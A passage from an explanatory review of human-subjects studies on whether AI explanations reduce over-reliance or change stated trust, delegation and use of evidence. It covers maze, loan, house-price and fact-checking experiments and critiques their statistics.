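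If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents. If a right answer earns only one cent, checking is worth 0.2 cents, and few people would make much effort for that. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

They tested this idea with 731 people who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. They found that:

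- Highlighted routes reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but had no clear effect in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide.
- Written directions, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than giving no explanation.
- People relied on wrong suggestions less when the bonus for each right answer was 50 cents instead of one cent.
- Nobody followed a wrong suggestion when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw this version.

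The estimated reduction in the largest mazes was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, which isn't a percentage. The interval excludes zero, and people's accuracy also improved. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately kept the AI's accuracy the same, so these experiments can't show whether explanations help people tell a good AI from a bad one.

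Their account could explain why written arguments didn't help people with the law questions. Checking an argument about a logic problem may take almost as much work as solving the problem.

A route through a maze is an unusual explanation because it proves that the suggested exit is right, so people can check it without knowing how the AI found it. A heat map on a head scan may show which area influenced the software, but a radiologist still has to decide whether there is a bleed. The maze results are therefore good evidence that people benefit from being able to check an answer easily, but much weaker evidence that they benefit from understanding a model.

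### The average effect on stated trust

Most research on explanations measures what people say about their trust, and the average effect seems to be positive but small. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Explainability would then account for about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment with groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.4.

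Results varied widely between the 90 studies, so the average is a poor predictor of what any particular explanation will do. Sixty of the studies used questionnaires and the other 30 measured trust qualitatively. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence about stated trust, not about reliance or the quality of decisions.

Newer studies also have conflicting results. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers reported more trust in an AI when it gave reasons and explained specific changes in the code than when it only recommended accepting or rejecting them. But *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found no significant difference in overall stated trust between three kinds of AI support (p = 0.187). Concept bottleneck models first identify concepts people recognize, then use them to produce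 an answer.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, October 2025) reported a much larger effect. Participants reviewed loan applications with an AI's recommendations and rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of important factors, 3.87 with more detail, and 4.22 when participants could question the AI about its recommendation.

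These four conditions had only 15 participants in total, so one or two unusual people could have changed an average considerably. Trust was also only self-reported. The website recorded people's decisions, but the results don't cover whether explanations changed them.

Unlike in the food, review and maze experiments, each person in Sunny's experiment used both a good AI, which was about 90% accurate, and a bad one, which was about 65% accurate. Miller recommends this kind of comparison. But Sunny doesn't report the average trust in each AI for each kind of explanation, so readers can't tell whether explanations raised trust in the good AI more than in the bad one.

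Language models can also explain other explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026), 128 people read a language model's descriptions of charts meant to explain another AI. Asked whether the descriptions had changed their understanding of the AI or their trust in it, 62.5% described an improvement in one or both. Another 16.4% said they trusted it less, were skeptical or trusted it as much as before.

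That question treats understanding and trust as alternatives, so the 62.5% figure can't show how many people trusted the AI more.

### Handing over the decision

None of the experiments above asked people to hand over a decision before seeing the AI's answer. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, did so with 236 people who estimated house prices. One group saw no explanations and the others saw one of three kinds:

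- *Feature importance scores* showed how much each fact about the house mattered to the AI's estimate.
- *Point counterfactuals* gave one set of changes that would alter the estimate, such as adding exactly 20 square meters.
- *Interval counterfactuals* gave ranges of changes that would do so, such as adding between 15 and 30 square meters.

Participants first estimated house prices while seeing the AI's prediction and explanation. Later, for each new house, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. This was essentially a test of whether they trusted the AI enough to delegate to it.

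Only the group with interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01). The coefficient of 3.989 means that the odds of choosing the AI were about 54 times as high for people with the same underlying tendency to choose it. The difference between the groups' averages would be smaller.

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so their results don't support their conclusion that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior to the other two. The effect also disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house. People in every group then chose the AI more than half the time.

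People with interval counterfactuals made better estimates than people without explanations when they could see the AI's prediction (p < 0.05). They had also become more willing to delegate, but they were no better at guessing what the AI would predict for new houses, so this test did not show that they understood the AI any better.

Delegating was probably sensible, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But Röber and colleagues varied the explanations and the available information without varying the AI's accuracy, so their results can't show whether the extra trust was warranted.

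### How well stated trust predicts behavior

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies of automation and found that the correlation between people's trust in a system and their dependence on it was, on average, "quite low". This is a problem for researchers who measure only stated trust, because they often hope it will indicate what people do.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) examined this relationship for explanations written by a language model. They gave 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, people saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents with the evidence it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong about half the claims.

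One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw text that only restated the verdict and the level of certainty.

| | No real explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
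| Rated helpfulness of the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict (p = 0.16) or how much they said they trusted the AI. But people who saw them found them helpful and opened less of the evidence. In this experiment, reading less evidence didn't clearly lead to worse decisions. It might if people had no other reason to doubt an explanation that misrepresented the evidence.

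Across all 208 people, stated trust had a correlation of 0.425 with reported use of the AI's verdicts but only 0.26 with reported use of its explanations, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in how often people said they used explanations. People with higher trust reported using the evidence less often (a correlation of −0.29). Because people reported their own use of each kind of information, these correlations don't show how stated trust relates to observed behavior.

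The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment and calls the trust questionnaire a measure of subjective reliance, so the correlation it reports isn't separate evidence from the 0.425 figure.

The correlations also seem to contain a mistake. Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation between trust and use of the AI's verdicts across all participants (0.425), but negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This can happen when groups have very different averages on both measures, but these groups had similar levels of trust and used the verdicts about equally often. At least one set of figures is therefore probably wrong, and the 0.425 needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

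Some kinds of stated trust may predict behavior better than others. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several aspects of people's trust in a chatbot and whether they relied on it when making a decision. Only trust in its competence, the aspect closest to confidence, had a significant positive effect on reliance, and the effect was small (standardized coefficient 0.209, p = 0.040).

People can also rely heavily on a system they say they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI made things up and was bad at math, but they still used it a lot because it was convenient. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." An explanation that made these students trust AI more might hardly change how much they used it, since they already used it for convenience.

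### Which sense of trust explanations affect

Explanations seem to affect comfort most reliably, or at least the feeling of understanding that comfort depends on. In the food experiment, explanations made people feel they understood the AI better, but only by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Eiband's nutrition app produced a similar feeling even when its explanations were empty, and Chromik's study suggests that a test can remove the feeling. The evidence for comfort itself is indirect because these experiments didn't measure whether people were at ease with the AI.

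The effect on confidence is less dependable. Explanations raise stated trust a little on average, but some don't raise it, and those that make little sense can lower it. Explanations would give people warranted confidence only if they raised trust more for better models, and there is little evidence that they do.

There is even less evidence that explanations make people more willing to delegate. In the house-price experiment, only one of the three kinds of explanation had a significant effect, and only when people had all the facts about the house.
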